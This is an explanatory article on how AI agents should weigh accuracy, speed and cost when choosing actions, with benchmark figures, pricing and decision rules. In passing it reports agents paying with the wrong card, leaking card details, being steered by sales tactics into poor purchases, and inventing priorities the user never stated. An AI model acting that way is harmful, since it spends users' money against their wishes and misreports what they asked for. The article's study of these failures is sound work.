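# How AI agents should choose actions when users state how accuracy, speed and cost trade off

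## What an agent chooses between, and what accuracy, speed and cost mean

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading what they return. The programmer Simon Willison defined it similarly in 2025: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is anything the agent can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter, a database or another model. At each step the agent takes one action, which may be a tool call, an answer, a check on earlier work, a question to the user, or a decision to stop.

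The actions open to an agent differ in how likely they are to help, how long they take and what they cost. Users also differ in what they want. Someone checking a drug dose is more likely to wait for a second source than someone looking for a café. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, separates agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model and tool calls in advance. A workflow's programmer settles the balance between accuracy, speed and cost once, while writing the code, but an agent has to do so again at every step. The guide warns that both kinds of system "often trade latency and cost for better task performance", where latency is the delay before a result arrives.

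### One short task, step by step

Suppose a user asks how far it is by bicycle from one named building to another in West Lafayette, Indiana. Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026) put questions like this into *LimoBench*, a set of 82 street-level queries, and ran models on them with and without a kit of 12 map tools. With the tools, a run might go like this:

1. The agent reads the question. It could answer now from what the model absorbed in training, reason for longer and then answer, pass the question to a stronger model, or look the buildings up.
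2. It calls a tool that turns a place name into coordinates, once for each building. The tool returns a ranked list. If two places fit the name, the agent can take the top one, search further, or ask the user which one is meant.
3. It calls a routing tool with the two places and the cycling setting, and gets a distance.
4. It can answer straight away, or first check the distance, for instance against the straight line between the two points.

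Choudhary and colleagues measured several of these options for GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap OpenAI model. "Effort" in the table is the setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. The figures are averages over the 70 plainly worded questions.

| How the model answers | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Dollars per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, low effort | 3.1% | 6.18 | 0.19 |
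| From memory, high effort | 4.3% | 28.47 | 0.74 |
| With map tools, low effort | 99.3% | 6.36 | 0.42 |
| With map tools, high effort | 99.7% | 10.43 | 0.57 |

Reasoning for longer without the tools takes more than four times as long and gains almost nothing, because the model can't work out a street layout it never learned. A stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, does little better, reaching 11.5% from memory. Using the tools more than doubles the cost and adds about a fifth of a second. The delay would be longer with a remote service, since the map services ran on the experimenters' own machine. This ranking applies to questions of this kind, whereas answering from memory would be the best choice for a question like the capital of France.

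The effects of checking and asking are harder to quantify. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and searched the logs from three of them for signs of verification, such as writing a test or cross-referencing search results. Agents that verified were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Easier tasks may explain some of that gap, because agents more often get far enough on them to have something worth verifying.

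Twelve of the LimoBench questions use loose descriptions instead of official names, and in two failed runs the agent picked the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle. Asking the user which one they meant would probably have prevented the mistake. At high effort, the agent got all 12 questions right in all three runs without asking, but it took 17.26 seconds a question, compared with 8.65 at low effort. With so few questions, the difference in accuracy amounts to a couple of answers.

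### Accuracy

Before an agent acts, accuracy means the probability that the final result will be right if the agent takes the action and then continues sensibly. Looking up a building doesn't answer the user's question by itself, but it makes a correct final answer more likely, and the action's value in accuracy is the size of that increase. After the task, accuracy is a score based on criteria that someone has to choose. LimoBench accepts a coordinate within 50 meters of the true one and a route within 1% of the true distance. When the answer is a list, it gives partial credit based on the overlap between the agent's list and the correct one. A coordinate that is 50 meters off might be useless to a user who needs a particular door of a large building.

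A score also hides differences between failures. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. The score leaves out the stakes, meaning how much the user loses if the result is wrong or an action goes badly, including whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Speed

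Speed here means the time until the user has a usable result. Vendors more often advertise tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per second. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, the mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, but this gain does not apply to the wait before the first token. In a hypothetical 60-second run, the model writes for 20 seconds and waits for search results and first tokens for the other 40. If it wrote 2.5 times as fast, the run would still take 48 seconds.

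An agent can also use many more tokens without taking much longer. In LimoBench, the map tools multiplied GPT-6 Luna's tokens by 7.7 but left the waiting time almost unchanged, because most of the extra tokens were tool descriptions and results, which the model reads much faster than it writes.

OpenAI charges more for faster output. In its *Flagship models* price list of November 2026, a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol cost $10 at the standard rate and $30 at the fastest one. The price falls to $6 for eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours, so the same model's output costs five times as much at the highest rate as at the lowest. An agent that doesn't know whether its user is waiting can't tell which price to pay.

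### Cost

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, a survey, write the running cost of an agent as

$$\text{Cost}_{\text{agent}} \approx \alpha N_{\text{tok}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{tool}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{tool}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{mem}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{mem}} + \mathbb{I}_{\text{retry}}\,\text{Cost}_{\text{retry}}$$

Here $N_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens the model generates and $\alpha$ is the price of each. Each $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the agent takes the corresponding action (using a tool, consulting a stored memory or retrying a failed step) and 0 otherwise. The terms interact because the output of one step becomes input to the next, and processing it again costs money. This is part of why the cost of running an agent is hard to predict.

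Tool fees can be much larger or much smaller than the cost of the model's tokens, depending on the model. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of the tokens in the search results. One cent is about 24 times the total cost of running GPT-6 Luna on a map question. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at $40 per million output tokens, one cent buys only 250 tokens, which is a paragraph or two.

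The formula has no term for two further costs. One is the money the action itself commits. An agent booking a flight may spend cents on tokens and hundreds of dollars on the ticket, and Kapoor and colleagues found agents paying for flights with the wrong card. Studies often leave this money out of their cost totals. In the supplier-selection experiment of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the final choice of supplier adds nothing to the total. That is reasonable for a study of when to ask, but a buyer would also need to know how much money the choice commits.

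The user's attention is the other omission. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) puts a figure on it. A judge model gives each question that an agent asks a value $v(q)$, and the question incurs an avoidability cost of

$$w(q) = 1 - \frac{v(q)}{10}$$

Asking a shopper for a size that only the shopper knows is valuable and so incurs little. Asking for a price that stands on the product page incurs a lot. The utility of a whole session is then

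$$U_\lambda = R - \lambda A$$

where $R$ is the task reward, $A$ the total attention cost, and $\lambda$ the amount of reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. Someone has to supply $\lambda$, and it will not be the same for a user at a desk and a user driving a car.

### The selection policy

The rule that turns all this into a choice is the selection policy:

$$\pi(\text{action} \mid \text{tools}, \text{situation}, \text{priorities})$$

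The expression gives the probability that the agent takes each possible action, given the three inputs after the bar. A programmer can write this rule by hand, or a model can learn it.

*Tools* covers the tools the agent can call and what it knows about each one: its name, description, accepted inputs, and ideally its price and usual delay. *Situation* covers what the agent can observe, including the request, the results so far, any failed calls, and the time and money remaining. It excludes anything the agent cannot see, such as an undetected error in where the map database places a building. *Priorities* covers what the user has stated about the trade-off, whether as a weight (such as a price on delay), a cap (such as a deadline), or a ranking of accuracy, speed and cost.

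Published formalisms look similar. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to direct larger ones. It writes the policy as $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$, the probability of taking action $a_k$ at step $k$ given the history $h_k$, which holds the instruction and every earlier action and result. Each action has a cost, a latency and a number between 0 and 1 for how well it suits the user's preferences. The goal is to maximize correctness and fit with preferences while minimizing total cost and total latency. Taken literally, that goal doesn't determine which action is best when its parts conflict, as they usually do. ToolOrchestra therefore adds a list of preference numbers during training to set how much of one part is worth how much of another.

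The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* distinguishes ordinal preferences, where only the ranking matters, from cardinal preferences, where the size of the difference also matters. For example, a robot that knows only that Sam prefers cappuccino to black coffee can't tell how long Sam will wait for the cappuccino.

### The frontier

An agent can rule out some options before the user states a priority. For the map questions, answering from memory at low effort has low cost and low accuracy. Answering from memory at high effort costs much more and is hardly more accurate. Using the map tools at low effort costs less than answering from memory at high effort and is far more accurate, so no user has a reason to choose long reasoning without tools. The options that remain after removing every option for which another is better on one quantity and no worse on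 the other form the frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

High effort with the map tools can also be ruled out. Medium effort scored the same 99.7%, and the published percentages imply that it cost about 52 cents per thousand questions instead of 57 and took about nine and a half seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model at the far right of the chart, answered every question correctly with the same tools, at $4.53 per thousand. Moving along the frontier always means giving something up, and the gain can be tiny. The step from 99.3% to 99.7% amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 210.

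Evaluating agents this way goes back at least to *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which plotted agent designs by accuracy and dollar cost together. Kapoor and colleagues later found that on average fewer than a third of the models they tested were on the frontier for a given benchmark, and that the most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Newer models have replaced the 2025 models they tested, so the names on those frontiers are of little use now. Frontiers also shift when prices change, even if the models stay the same. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, which moves every o3 point toward lower cost.

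The systems on the frontier also change when answer quality is compared against time instead of cost. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports four systems on its frontier of quality against cost and three on a frontier of quality against time, with two systems on both. Users who need a fast answer should therefore choose from a different list than users who need to limit cost.

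### Implicit and explicit trade-offs

The frontier narrows the options but doesn't determine which one to choose. Every agent still chooses one, and so makes some trade-off. In most cases the trade-off is implicit, a by-product of training and of instructions that the user never sees. Su and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models the job of delegating work to other models. Without any user asking for it, GPT-5 passed most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, relied heavily on the expensive GPT-5.

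Developers also put trade-offs into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes one prompt instructing the agent to pick the most thorough option even if it is much slower, and another instructing it never to allocate more than the bare minimum. Both instructions are clear, but neither includes a rate of exchange, so the agent can't tell from them when a thorough option is too slow or a minimal allocation does too much damage.

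A trade-off is explicit when somebody states it separately from the agent's estimates of what each action will achieve. *RouteAlign* (2026), a system that chooses which model should answer each request, scores each candidate's expected quality, then applies a cost preference expressed as a single number. Setting that number to zero while leaving the quality scores unchanged raised spending from $110.42 to $124.82. Answer quality barely changed, with one average rising by 0.25 points and another falling by 0.37. Because only the cost preference had changed, the operator could tell how little the extra spending had achieved. If an agent had learned to limit spending through training, the same experiment would require retraining the model or rewording a prompt, which might also change other behavior.

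The first question is how an agent should choose its next action once a user has said how accuracy, speed and cost trade off. The second is whether stating the trade-off makes the agent's behavior easier to predict, inspect and measure, or only adds a number the agent may ignore.

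## Rules for combining accuracy, speed and cost

After an agent has discarded every option that another one beats outright, it still needs a rule for choosing among the rest. Three rules from decision theory match things that users say. A weighted sum suits a user who can put a price on a mistake and on a minute of waiting. Caps suit a user with a deadline or a spending limit. A priority order suits a user who says that accuracy comes first and that cost matters only between equally accurate options.

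The rules are easiest to compare on one menu. Suppose an agent has four ways to finish a task, with these hypothetical figures:

| Option | Chance of being right | Seconds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answer from memory | 0.70 | 5 | 0.01 |
| B: search once, then answer | 0.85 | 30 | 0.05 |
| C: pass the task to a stronger model and check its answer | 0.95 | 240 | 0.60 |
| D: search several times, then answer | 0.87 | 120 | 0.30 |

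All four are on the frontier, because every gain in accuracy takes more time and more money.

### A weighted sum

The weighted sum gives each option a score in dollars:

$$U = V p - c - w t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the result is right, $c$ is the cost in dollars and $t$ is the time in seconds. $V$ is the value of being right rather than wrong, and $w$ is what a second of delay costs the user. The agent takes the option with the highest $U$.

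$V$ combines two amounts. If a right answer gains the user $G$ and a wrong one loses $L$, the expected result before costs is

$$pG - (1-p)L = (G+L)\,p - L$$

The last term is the same for every way of answering, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and $V = G + L$. The term does matter if one option is to give no answer, because the user then avoids the loss $L$. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses an equivalent score, in which the price of an error is what the user would pay to avoid one.

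The scores for three different users look like this:

| Option | V = $1, w = $0.002 | V = $20, w = $0.002 | V = $1, w = $0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 13.98 | **0.64** |
| B | **0.74** | 16.89 | 0.50 |
| C | −0.13 | **17.92** | −2.05 |
| D | 0.33 | 16.86 | −0.63 |

At a weight of $0.002 per second, the user's time is worth $7.20 an hour, and at $0.01 per second it is worth $36. One search is best for the first user. The second user has more to lose from a mistake and should pay for the stronger model. The third is in a hurry and should accept an answer from the agent's memory.

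The formula also shows where the choice changes. Moving from B to C adds 0.10 to the chance of being right, $0.55 to the bill and 210 seconds to the wait. At $0.002 per second, that wait costs $0.42. C is therefore better than B when $0.10V$ exceeds $0.97, which means $V > \$9.70$. By the same calculation, B becomes better than A at $0.60. B is the right choice between those two values, so an agent can choose it even if the user says only that a mistake would cost "a few dollars".

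A weighted sum also suits agents because they act over many steps. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows that a weighted sum of several totals equals the total of the weighted sums at each step. An agent can therefore subtract a penalty for each tool call as it happens, and planning methods built for a single reward still work. Money already spent is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent can ignore it when comparing actions.

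The drawback is that someone has to express everything in common units. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, ask how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed improvement in another. In the example, the question is how many cents the user would pay to have the answer ten seconds sooner. Many people have no ready reply. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives, and that decision analysts therefore usually present the alternatives before asking about preferences. A user who can't name $V$ may find it easy to choose between an 85% chance of a correct answer in half a minute for five cents and a 95% chance in four minutes for 60 cents. Choosing the second would imply a $V$ of at least $9.70 if delay costs that user $0.002 a second.

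The weighted sum also assumes that each quantity contributes to the score independently of the others. MacCrimmon (1968), in the RAND Corporation survey *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, shows how this assumption can mislead. In his example, a missile with very high explosive yield scores 2.05 if its accuracy is very low and 4.05 if its accuracy is very high. The accurate missile looks only about twice as good, although the inaccurate one may never destroy its target. He adds that people who use additive weights seldom check whether the assumption holds.

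The assumption fails when an answer loses its value at a particular moment. Suppose the user with $V = \$20$ has a train leaving in three minutes. The weighted sum still selects C, which takes four minutes. Raising $w$ above about $0.007 per second would make it select B, but would also penalize every second before the train leaves, even if waiting until then does the user no harm.

### What goes wrong when scores run from 0 to 1

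A designer without dollar values for accuracy and speed still has to make the quantities comparable. As MacCrimmon explains, if one quantity runs into the thousands and another stays below a hundred, the larger numbers will decide the result whatever the weights. An easy fix is to score each quantity from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, and then weight the scores. This is dangerous because the amount of accuracy the agent will give up for a given gain in speed then depends on which options happen to be available.

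Suppose the agent can choose only A or B, and the rule gives equal weight to accuracy and cost and ignores speed. B is more accurate but costs more, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for cost. A scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for cost. Both average 0.50, so the rule ranks them equally.

When C is added, A still scores 0 on accuracy, but B scores 0.60 because its accuracy is 60% of the way from A's to C's. On cost, A scores 1 and B scores 0.93, since five cents is close to one cent when the most expensive option costs 60. The averages become 0.50 for A, 0.77 for B and 0.50 for C. Adding C makes B the clear winner, although A, B and the user's priorities haven't changed and the agent doesn't choose C.

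The implied value of a right answer, $V$, explains the change. With two options, the accuracy scale covers a range of 0.15 and the cost scale a range of $0.04. Equal weights treat these ranges as equally valuable, which implies $V = 0.04/0.15$, or about $0.27. Adding C widens the ranges to 0.25 and $0.59, which raises the implied $V$ to $2.36, almost nine times as much.

The actions available to an agent may change whenever somebody connects a tool or a service goes down, so "equal weights" can mean a different priority from one run to the next. The designer can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at $0 and $1 for cost, but that still means choosing a dollar value for accuracy. With $V$ fixed at $1 and no charge for delay, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.80 whether or not C is available.

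### Best accuracy under caps

A user who can't price a second may still know when a meeting starts. The caps rule uses only limits of this sort:

$$\text{maximize } p \quad \text{subject to} \quad c \le K \ \text{ and } \ t \le T$$

where $K$ is the most the agent may spend and $T$ is the deadline. With a $0.40 cap and no deadline, A, B and D qualify, and D wins with a 0.87 chance of being right. With a 20-second deadline, only A qualifies. A designer can also turn the rule around by asking for the cheapest option that reaches a minimum accuracy. With a minimum of 0.86, that again selects D.

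Under a cap, unlike a weight, good results elsewhere can't make up for a violation. Roijers and colleagues note that any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all. This is right for a prepaid balance of 40 cents, because the agent can't spend more than that. It makes less sense when the user typed $0.59 without much thought. That cap excludes C, so the user loses eight percentage points of accuracy when a limit one cent higher would have allowed it.

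The rule also gives no credit for savings below the cap. With the $0.40 cap, it picks D over B, although D costs $0.25 more and takes 90 seconds longer for a gain of two percentage points in accuracy. For the user with $V = \$1$ and $w = \$0.002$, D is worth 41 cents less than B, so the rule leaves this user worse off than a weighted sum would.

Sometimes no option qualifies. If the deadline is four seconds, for example, even answering from memory is too slow. The agent must then do something the rule doesn't cover, such as missing the deadline or declining the task.

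In a task with many steps, the agent also has to track what it has spent. If an earlier step used $0.15 of the $0.40 cap, D no longer fits, and B becomes the most accurate option. Under a weighted sum, the earlier $0.15 would make no difference. Averages are also less useful under caps. Suppose a tool takes 20 seconds nine times out of ten and two minutes the tenth time. Its average of 30 seconds is enough to compute the weighted sum, but the tool would miss a 60-second deadline in one run out of ten.

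Some agents may take the first option that meets every requirement instead of looking for the best. MacCrimmon traces this method to the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing, and observes that the choice depends on the order in which the decision-maker finds the alternatives. If the requirements are at least 80% accuracy and a cost of at most $0.40, both B and D pass, so the agent may choose whichever comes first in its list of tools.

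### An ordering

An ordering ranks the quantities and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. With accuracy first, cost second and time third, option $i$ beats option $j$ if

$$p_i > p_j, \quad \text{or} \quad p_i = p_j \text{ and } c_i < c_j, \quad \text{or} \quad p_i = p_j,\ c_i = c_j \text{ and } t_i < t_j$$

Decision theorists call this a lexicographic rule, because a dictionary likewise sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. It needs less from the user than a weighted sum, since the user ranks the criteria without giving numbers. In the example, putting accuracy first selects C, and putting either cost or time first selects A. No ordering selects B, even though B is the best choice for a wide range of users under the weighted sum.

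The lower priorities hardly ever affect the choice, because two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal. If a fifth option were right 95.1% of the time, took an hour and cost $50, an agent that puts accuracy first would choose it over C, paying $49.40 more for an extra tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. An estimate of $p$ is unlikely to be precise enough to show that the gain is real.

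It is tempting to fix this by treating small differences as ties. Suppose the agent ignores any difference in accuracy of nine percentage points or less, and then prefers the cheaper option. Comparing pairs gives these results:

- D beats C, because they are eight points apart and D is cheaper.
- B beats D, because they are two points apart and B is cheaper.
- C beats B, because they are ten points apart and C is more accurate.

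The preferences run in a circle, so the final choice depends on which pair the agent compares first.

Measuring every option against the most accurate one removes the circle. C and D are within nine points of the best, and D is cheaper, so the agent chooses D. But if C becomes unavailable, D is the most accurate option left, B is within nine points of it, and the agent chooses B. Removing an option the agent wasn't going to choose changes its decision, just as adding C did with the rescaled scores.

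An ordering resembles a weighted sum with a very large weight on the first criterion. On this menu, any $V$ above $9.70 gives the same choice as putting accuracy first, as long as delay costs $0.002 per second. If the menu also included something like the $50 option, putting accuracy first would select it, but a weighted sum would prefer it to C only if $V$ were more than $56,000. Few users who say "accuracy comes first" would agree to that figure. An ordering is therefore a reasonable default for breaking near-exact ties in cost or speed, but a poor interpretation of what most people say.

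### A frontier option that no weights select

D is on the frontier, and either a cost cap or an accuracy minimum can select it. A weighted sum with constant prices for money and time never does. Moving from B to D adds 12.5 cents and 45 seconds for each percentage point of accuracy, while moving from D to C adds only 3.75 cents and 15 seconds per point. A user who accepts the first rate would therefore also accept the second and choose C. A user who rejects the first rate would do best with A or B, or with C if the lower second rate makes the whole move from B to C worthwhile.

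On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, the straight line from B to C passes through 89.5% at a cost of $0.30. D has the same cost but only 87% accuracy, so it falls below the line. D is also below the line when time replaces cost, since the line reaches 89.3% at D's time of 120 seconds. Choosing by a set of weights is equivalent to moving a line of fixed slope down the chart until it first touches an option. That line can touch A, B or C first, but never D, because D lies below the line between B and C. Roijers and colleagues call the options that some set of weights selects the convex hull. The frontier can also contain options outside the convex hull.

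Anyone with many tasks to run can reach points on the line by splitting the tasks between B and C. Sending one task in five to C and the rest to B gives an average accuracy of 87%, the same as D, but takes an average of 72 seconds and $0.16 per task, compared with 120 seconds and $0.30 for D. The mixture therefore scores higher than D if the user gives any weight to time or money. Its weighted score is an average of B's and C's scores, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the mixture and also beats D. If the user gives no weight to time or money, C beats D because it is more accurate.

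A company running thousands of similar tasks mostly cares about averages, so it can skip D and use the mixture instead. But a user with a single task gets only one draw from the mixture. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where flipping a coin to decide what a patient receives may be unacceptable. A hard limit on each task also rules out the mixture, because one task in five would cost $0.60 and break a $0.40 cap.

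A person can also want the middle option for its own sake. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, the owner of mining equipment can send it to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the last because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. No weights would make a weighted sum choose that site, so a weighted sum is the wrong rule for this owner.

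With suitable weights, the Tchebycheff rule can reach any point on the frontier, unlike a weighted sum. It measures how far each option falls short of an ideal on each quantity and chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Suppose the ideal is 0.95 accuracy at a cost of $0.01, a full unit of accuracy is worth $4, and time is ignored. D falls short by 0.08 in accuracy, worth $0.32, and by $0.29 in cost, so its largest shortfall is $0.32. The largest shortfall is $0.40 for B, $0.59 for C and $1.00 for A, so the rule chooses D. However, users would have to think in terms of worst shortfalls, which are harder to explain than a price, and agents would lose the step-by-step arithmetic that makes the weighted sum convenient.

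### Shadow prices

Caps and weights look like different kinds of instruction, but under some conditions one translates into the other. The link is the shadow price of a cap, which is how much the best achievable result improves when the cap rises by one unit. For a spending cap $K$, with no limit on time, the standard method replaces the capped problem with

$$\text{maximize } p - \lambda (c - K)$$

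where $\lambda$ is the shadow price, measured in chance of success per dollar. Dividing by $\lambda$ and dropping the constant leaves $p/\lambda - c$, which is the weighted sum with $V = 1/\lambda$ and no charge for delay.

With an average budget of $0.40 per task, an operator's best plan is to send about 64% of tasks to C and 36% to B, for an average accuracy of 91.4%. Accuracy would rise by $0.10/0.55$, or about 0.18, per extra dollar of average budget, so one more cent adds about 0.18 percentage points. The matching value of a correct answer is $V = \$5.50$, at which B and C score the same. The budget is too small if a correct answer is worth more than $5.50 and too large if it is worth less.

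In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) derive the shadow price of a token. They consider a chain of LLM stages that must all succeed, and assume that a stage's reliability rises with its output length $L_j$ in proportion to $1 - e^{-\beta_j L_j}$. Each additional token therefore helps less than the one before, and $\beta_j$ determines how quickly the stage improves. In their model, a deadline and a spending cap both reduce to a maximum number of tokens. Only the tighter limit affects the answer, so the looser one has a shadow price of zero.

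The best allocation makes the gain from one more token equal at every stage. In one example, five stages share 12,000 tokens, with about 4,200 going to the slowest-improving stage and under 1,300 to the fastest. The shadow price is about 0.00007, so 100 more tokens would raise the chance of overall success by roughly 0.7% of its current value. The example assumes a curve for how each stage improves with more tokens and treats stage failures as independent, so the figures illustrate the method but don't predict how a real workflow behaves.

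The translation works here because returns always diminish. They don't in the four-option menu, where the second part of the move from B to C costs less per point than the first. Zellinger and Thomson prove that trying every combination of prices recovers the whole frontier, assuming that every set of prices matches some set of caps and vice versa. Option D violates that assumption because a $0.40 cap selects it but no set of prices does.

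When there are only a few options, the shadow price also jumps as the cap rises. For a single task, raising the cap from $0.40 to $0.59 doesn't change the result, so the shadow price over that range is zero. At $0.60 the agent can afford C, which adds eight percentage points. An agent that reported the shadow price at $0.40 would be telling the user that more money is useless. It would do better to report the next cap at which the choice changes and the gain from raising the cap that far.

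### Caps first, weights within them

Many users have both a real limit and a rough sense of what things are worth. The mixed rule removes the options that break a cap and then scores the others with the weighted sum:

$$\text{maximize } V p - c - w t \quad \text{subject to} \quad c \le K \ \text{ and } \ t \le T$$

This rule handles the train example correctly. A three-minute deadline excludes C, and the agent doesn't have to put a high dollar value on every second before the deadline. The rule also avoids the waste that caps alone allow. With a $0.40 cap, $V = \$1$ and $w = \$0.002$, the agent chooses B and leaves most of the money unspent.

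At $V = \$20$, the mixed rule still chooses B over D under that cap, by 16.89 to 16.86. It chooses D only when $V$ exceeds $21.50, and those users would have preferred C if the cap had allowed it. For the user with $V = \$20$, the cap lowers the score from 17.92 to 16.89, a loss of $1.03. An agent can calculate this loss because the rule includes both a cap and weights and keeps them separate; it couldn't do so with only one of them. It can then tell the user that allowing another 20 cents would be worth more than a dollar, after subtracting the extra fees and the value of the extra time.

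MacCrimmon similarly concluded in 1968 that combining methods may often be more feasible than using any single one. He considered minimum requirements most useful for narrowing the alternatives before choosing among the rest with another method. An agent has strong reason to combine caps with weights as long as the caps are limits that the user could not or would not pay to exceed. A cap that only reflects a general wish to save money does harm because it overrides the weights, which already reflect that wish.

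For such loose limits, a surcharge works better than a ban. Suppose each dollar beyond $0.40 counts as three dollars. At $V = \$20$, C's score falls from 17.92 to 17.52, and C still beats B. At $V = \$1$, C was already losing and now loses by more. A ban causes a sudden loss of accuracy when the limit is set one cent below C's price. The surcharge avoids this, but someone has to choose one more number.

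The caps in the mixed rule can still be impossible to meet, so the rule needs an instruction for when no option qualifies. The designer could rank the caps in the order they should be relaxed, or have the agent take the option that comes closest to meeting them. Asking the user is often better than either, but it takes time. If the deadline is four seconds and A takes five, asking whether the extra second is acceptable would probably take longer than producing the answer.

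## From a user's words and settings to a stated priority

Every rule for combining accuracy, speed and cost needs the user to give a weight, a cap or an order of importance. Users rarely state one directly. They write "quick answer, don't spend much", pick a mode from a menu, or say nothing and leave the agent with what it remembers about them. The agent has to turn this into a priority, and if it gets that priority wrong, even a good rule will lead to bad choices.

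| How the priority arrives | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | "Quick answer, don't spend much" | Faster and cheaper are better | How much accuracy to give up, and whether time or money matters more |
| A weight | "A minute of my time is worth 12 cents" | The exchange rate between time and money | What a correct answer is worth |
| A cap | "Spend at most 40 cents" | The limit | What to choose below the limit, and what to do if nothing fits |
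| A named mode | "Fast" or "pro" | How the developer runs the model | How much faster or better the result will be |
| An effort setting | "Low" or "high" | Roughly how much the model reasons | The time, cost and accuracy that follow |
| Memory | A note that the user always flies economy | What the user wanted on some earlier occasion | Whether that applies now |

A user who says "Quick answer, don't spend much" probably doesn't want to wait four minutes and pay 60 cents for a stronger model. But the request doesn't settle whether the agent should answer from memory in five seconds with a 70% chance of being right, or search for half a minute and reach 85%. "Quick answer" can also mean either an answer that arrives soon or a short one, and a two-line answer may take an hour of research.

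Numbers leave less to interpret than words, but the agent still has to know what they cover. If a user sets a limit of $40, it almost certainly applies to the price of the item when the request is for a birthday present, but probably to the cost of running the agent when the request is for a market report.

Some caps also cover less than a user might expect. OpenAI lets developers cap the number of output tokens in a response, including the reasoning tokens the model produces before its visible answer. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer. OpenAI recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, which would cost up to 25 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's standard price. The cap doesn't limit waiting time or tool fees, and it applies to a single response, while an agent usually needs several to finish a task.

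Named modes are vaguer. In pro mode, the model does more work on a difficult task, and the customer pays for the extra tokens at the usual rate. OpenAI warns of higher latency and token use but doesn't say how much higher. Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra has no latency guarantee, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*.

### When word order becomes a priority

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine simulated online marketplaces to test whether agents buy what the user asked for when the marketplace has an incentive to sell something else. Each request contains hard requirements, such as a maximum price, and preferences, such as the lowest weight and the longest battery life. Exactly one product in each catalog meets all the requirements and is best on every preference, so an agent that finds that product has no trade-off to make.

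Each task has a neutral version and a version that uses eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, rankings that favor certain products, and listed prices that omit part of the final cost. The products and prices are the same in both. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales techniques.

Li and colleagues tested how agents weigh preferences by changing only the order in which the user named two of them. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, five tasks at high effort, and it attempted each task ten times with each order. Each catalog held 2,112 products on 88 pages. The agent always stopped within the first three pages, so it never found the best product and had to trade off the two preferences among the products it had inspected. It bought the inspected product that was best on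 the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

The two counts add up to 86, but they should add up to about 50 if word order made no difference, unless a single inspected product was often best on both preferences. Agents also wrote in their reasoning that the user wanted to prioritize whichever preference came first, although the user had stated no priority. In effect, GPT-5.6-Sol treated the list as an order of priority, which is usually a poor interpretation even when people do say that one thing comes first.

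People often name the most important thing first, so an agent has some reason to guess a user's priorities from the order they're listed in. But if the agent doesn't tell the user what it guessed, the user has no chance to correct it.

The test is small, covering one model at one effort setting in one simulated general store. The five tasks involve five types of product, so each count of 50 comes from ten attempts at each of five cases. The preferences were also about product features, and an agent might treat "fast and cheap" and "cheap and fast" alike when the words describe its own work.

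### Writing down the objective before acting

In the remedy Li and colleagues propose, the model turns the request into a structured record before the agent opens the marketplace. The record contains the requirements, the preferences and only those priorities that the user explicitly stated, and it stays fixed for the whole task. Before buying, the agent can also call a verification tool to check whether it has searched enough and whether any missing or conflicting fact could still change the comparison.

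The table shows how often agents bought the best product in the steered marketplace. GPT-5.6-Terra is a cheaper sibling of GPT-5.6-Sol.

| Method | Terra, low effort, about 70 products per task | Sol, high effort, 2,112 products per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Same advice given as a prompt | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Record only | not reported | 6.7% |
| Verification tool only | not reported | 66.7% |
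| Record and verification tool | 66.7% | 80.0% |

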